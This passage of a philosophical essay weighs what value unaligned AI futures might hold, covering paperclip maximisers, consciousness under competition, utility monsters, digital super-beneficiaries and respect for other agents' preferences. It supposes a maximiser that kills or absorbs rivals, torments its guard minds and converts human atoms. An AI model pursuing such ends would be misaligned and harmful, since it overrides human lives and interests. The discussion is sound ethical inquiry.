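There is a hopeful argument that even a paperclip maximiser would end up creating vast numbers of minds. Paperclips can't defend themselves, and the maximiser can't foresee every danger from rivals or nature, so it needs flexible intelligence that can deal with surprises. It also can't keep all of that intelligence in one place. If a rival attacked an outpost 1,000 light years from the centre, the outpost would wait 2,000 years for a reply to its request for orders. The scattered minds would learn different things, face different conditions and have to make their own decisions. They would therefore become distinct individuals, as identical twins are, even though they all wanted paperclips.

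*No strong orthogonality from selection pressure* argues that if competition pushes all agents towards a single end point, that end point is the improvement of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. The essay accepts that this would not guarantee a result compatible with humans.

The argument gives a good reason to expect some intelligence wherever a maximiser has something to lose, but not necessarily much. Simple machines could make nearly all the paperclips while a few capable minds stood guard. If guards took up 0.1% of the territory, the other 99.9% would still be paperclips. A maximiser also needs fewer guards when it faces fewer threats, so once it had beaten or merged with its last rival, it could turn many of its guards into paperclips. A permanent stand-off would therefore produce more minds than a settlement would, and their whole purpose would be to wait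 for an attack.

More minds would be an improvement only if their lives were good. The guards might feel nothing, or they might live in constant fear because fear kept them alert. A maximiser would torment them if that made its paperclips safer.

Carlsmith considers the same possibilities for a world in which competition has favoured locust-like values. Carlsmith thinks the bleakest view, that competition would eliminate consciousness as an inefficiency, may be too gloomy. Locust-like agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so many of them would probably be highly intelligent, and any mind that can model itself and its surroundings may be conscious.

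Animals provide some evidence for this. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* notes that humans and octopuses are separated by more than 530 million years of evolution, and that their last common ancestor was an extremely primitive flatworm. If both are conscious, consciousness probably arose at least twice and may not be a rare accident. But both evolved with bodies to protect, so they are weak evidence about machines that engineers or competition optimised for something else.

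Theorists also disagree about whether general intelligence requires consciousness. Tomasik describes an argument by Murray Shanahan that it does. A mind facing an unfamiliar problem has to combine many of its parts in new ways, and according to one leading theory, this widespread sharing of information makes a brain conscious. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, replies that the mathematically optimal problem solvers studied in theory do not need anything like consciousness.

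Carlsmith thinks agents might feel pleasure when they got what they wanted, but he is less confident of this than he is that they would be conscious. He also doubts that agents which cooperated because it was useful would be kind to the weak. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. They conclude that engineers free of this pressure could design minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst torments. But a locust-like world would still be under this pressure, and if sudden destruction remained the greatest danger there, its minds might be conscious and feel more pain than joy.

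Carlsmith suggests that people might see such a world much as they see nature today. It could have constant change and great variety, unlike a universe of identical paperclips, but it would also have a lot of fighting. He thinks the chance of it being very bad is high enough that people should not simply let competition run.

### Minds with very large claims

Even if everyone agreed on which minds were conscious, some of those minds might benefit far more from resources than others. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If people ought to maximise total welfare, it seems they should all sacrifice themselves to the monster.

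The staple maximiser could be such a being. If it got 1,000 units of happiness from each staple and the paperclip maximiser got one from each paperclip, an even split would produce 50,050 units and a staple victory would produce 100,000. Each unit of matter taken from the paperclip maximiser, including the last, would raise the total.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn this thought experiment into a practical problem. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe several ways to make one. Fast hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Designers might leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures. Digital minds might also need far fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would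 provide 120 times as much life.

They also count the ease of copying software as a route to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being that outweighs everybody else with many beings that outweigh them together. A billion digital minds with ordinary lives would have a large combined claim, but none of them would be a utility monster. Someone who thinks that claims should be compared one individual at a time could refuse to let a human die for small benefits to a billion copies, but would find it harder to refuse one mind that stood to gain 1,000 times as much as the human would lose.

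People who reject utilitarianism still face part of the problem. If a government paid every citizen an equal basic income and gave citizenship to minds that could copy themselves in minutes, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. The copies would also outvote the humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some limits on copying might be fair. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes, or clone themselves before a vote, they would surely change their laws on reproduction and voting.

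"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because advanced technology would make even that share far larger than all the wealth humans have today.

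The compromise is attractive before the digital minds exist, but it may not last. Each unit of resources that humans kept would still do more good if a super-beneficiary had it, so the argument for taking it would be just as strong. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent, just as many people would object to parents genetically engineering obedient children.

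### Giving others' preferences weight

A paperclip maximiser could end up with all 100 units by buying out its rival or by killing it. If the two histories contain the same amount of welfare, a pure welfarist must judge them equally good. Carlsmith thinks much of human ethics concerns the difference between them. A decent agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, so their wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them. An agent that cared only about total happiness would not have this kind of respect. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so if the agent were powerful enough, it would have the same motive as a paperclip maximiser to use their atoms for something else.

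Giving preferences some weight doesn't mean doing whatever most agents want. If 99.99% of agents wanted paperclips, a pure preference utilitarian might have to spend a lifetime making them. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, partly because of paperclip maximisers and partly because it would also count the wishes of sadists. He asks only that people not kill, enslave or oppress agents with different values, that they help those agents on the agents' own terms where it takes little effort, and that they leave them alone in what is properly their own business.

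Carlsmith illustrates this with a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips and stacking them in their gardens. Few liberals would object. But suppose the group grows through honest work and trade until it controls most of the resources of the future, while everyone else still has secure property and far more wealth than people have today. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all the reachable universe into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. Yet he thinks competing with this group for unclaimed galaxies would justify much less force than resisting an invader. He would make an exception to privacy for anyone who used their own property to torture digital minds.

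This kind of respect might extend to agents that feel nothing. Carlsmith is open to that, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to let so much depend on it. Aliens might apply a similar test and find that humans lacked the feature they thought essential. To exclude thermostats without relying on consciousness, he suggests considering how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation. Tomasik would count even a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature, but only to a tiny degree. He would rather frustrate the "preferences" of ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

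Respect for boundaries leaves open many questions about how to divide resources, such as whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. It also doesn't ensure that the future contains anything good. A universe could keep everyone's property safe and make every law democratically, yet have lost love, joy and even consciousness. Carlsmith concludes that tolerance isn't enough, and that agents who care about such things also need enough power to preserve them.
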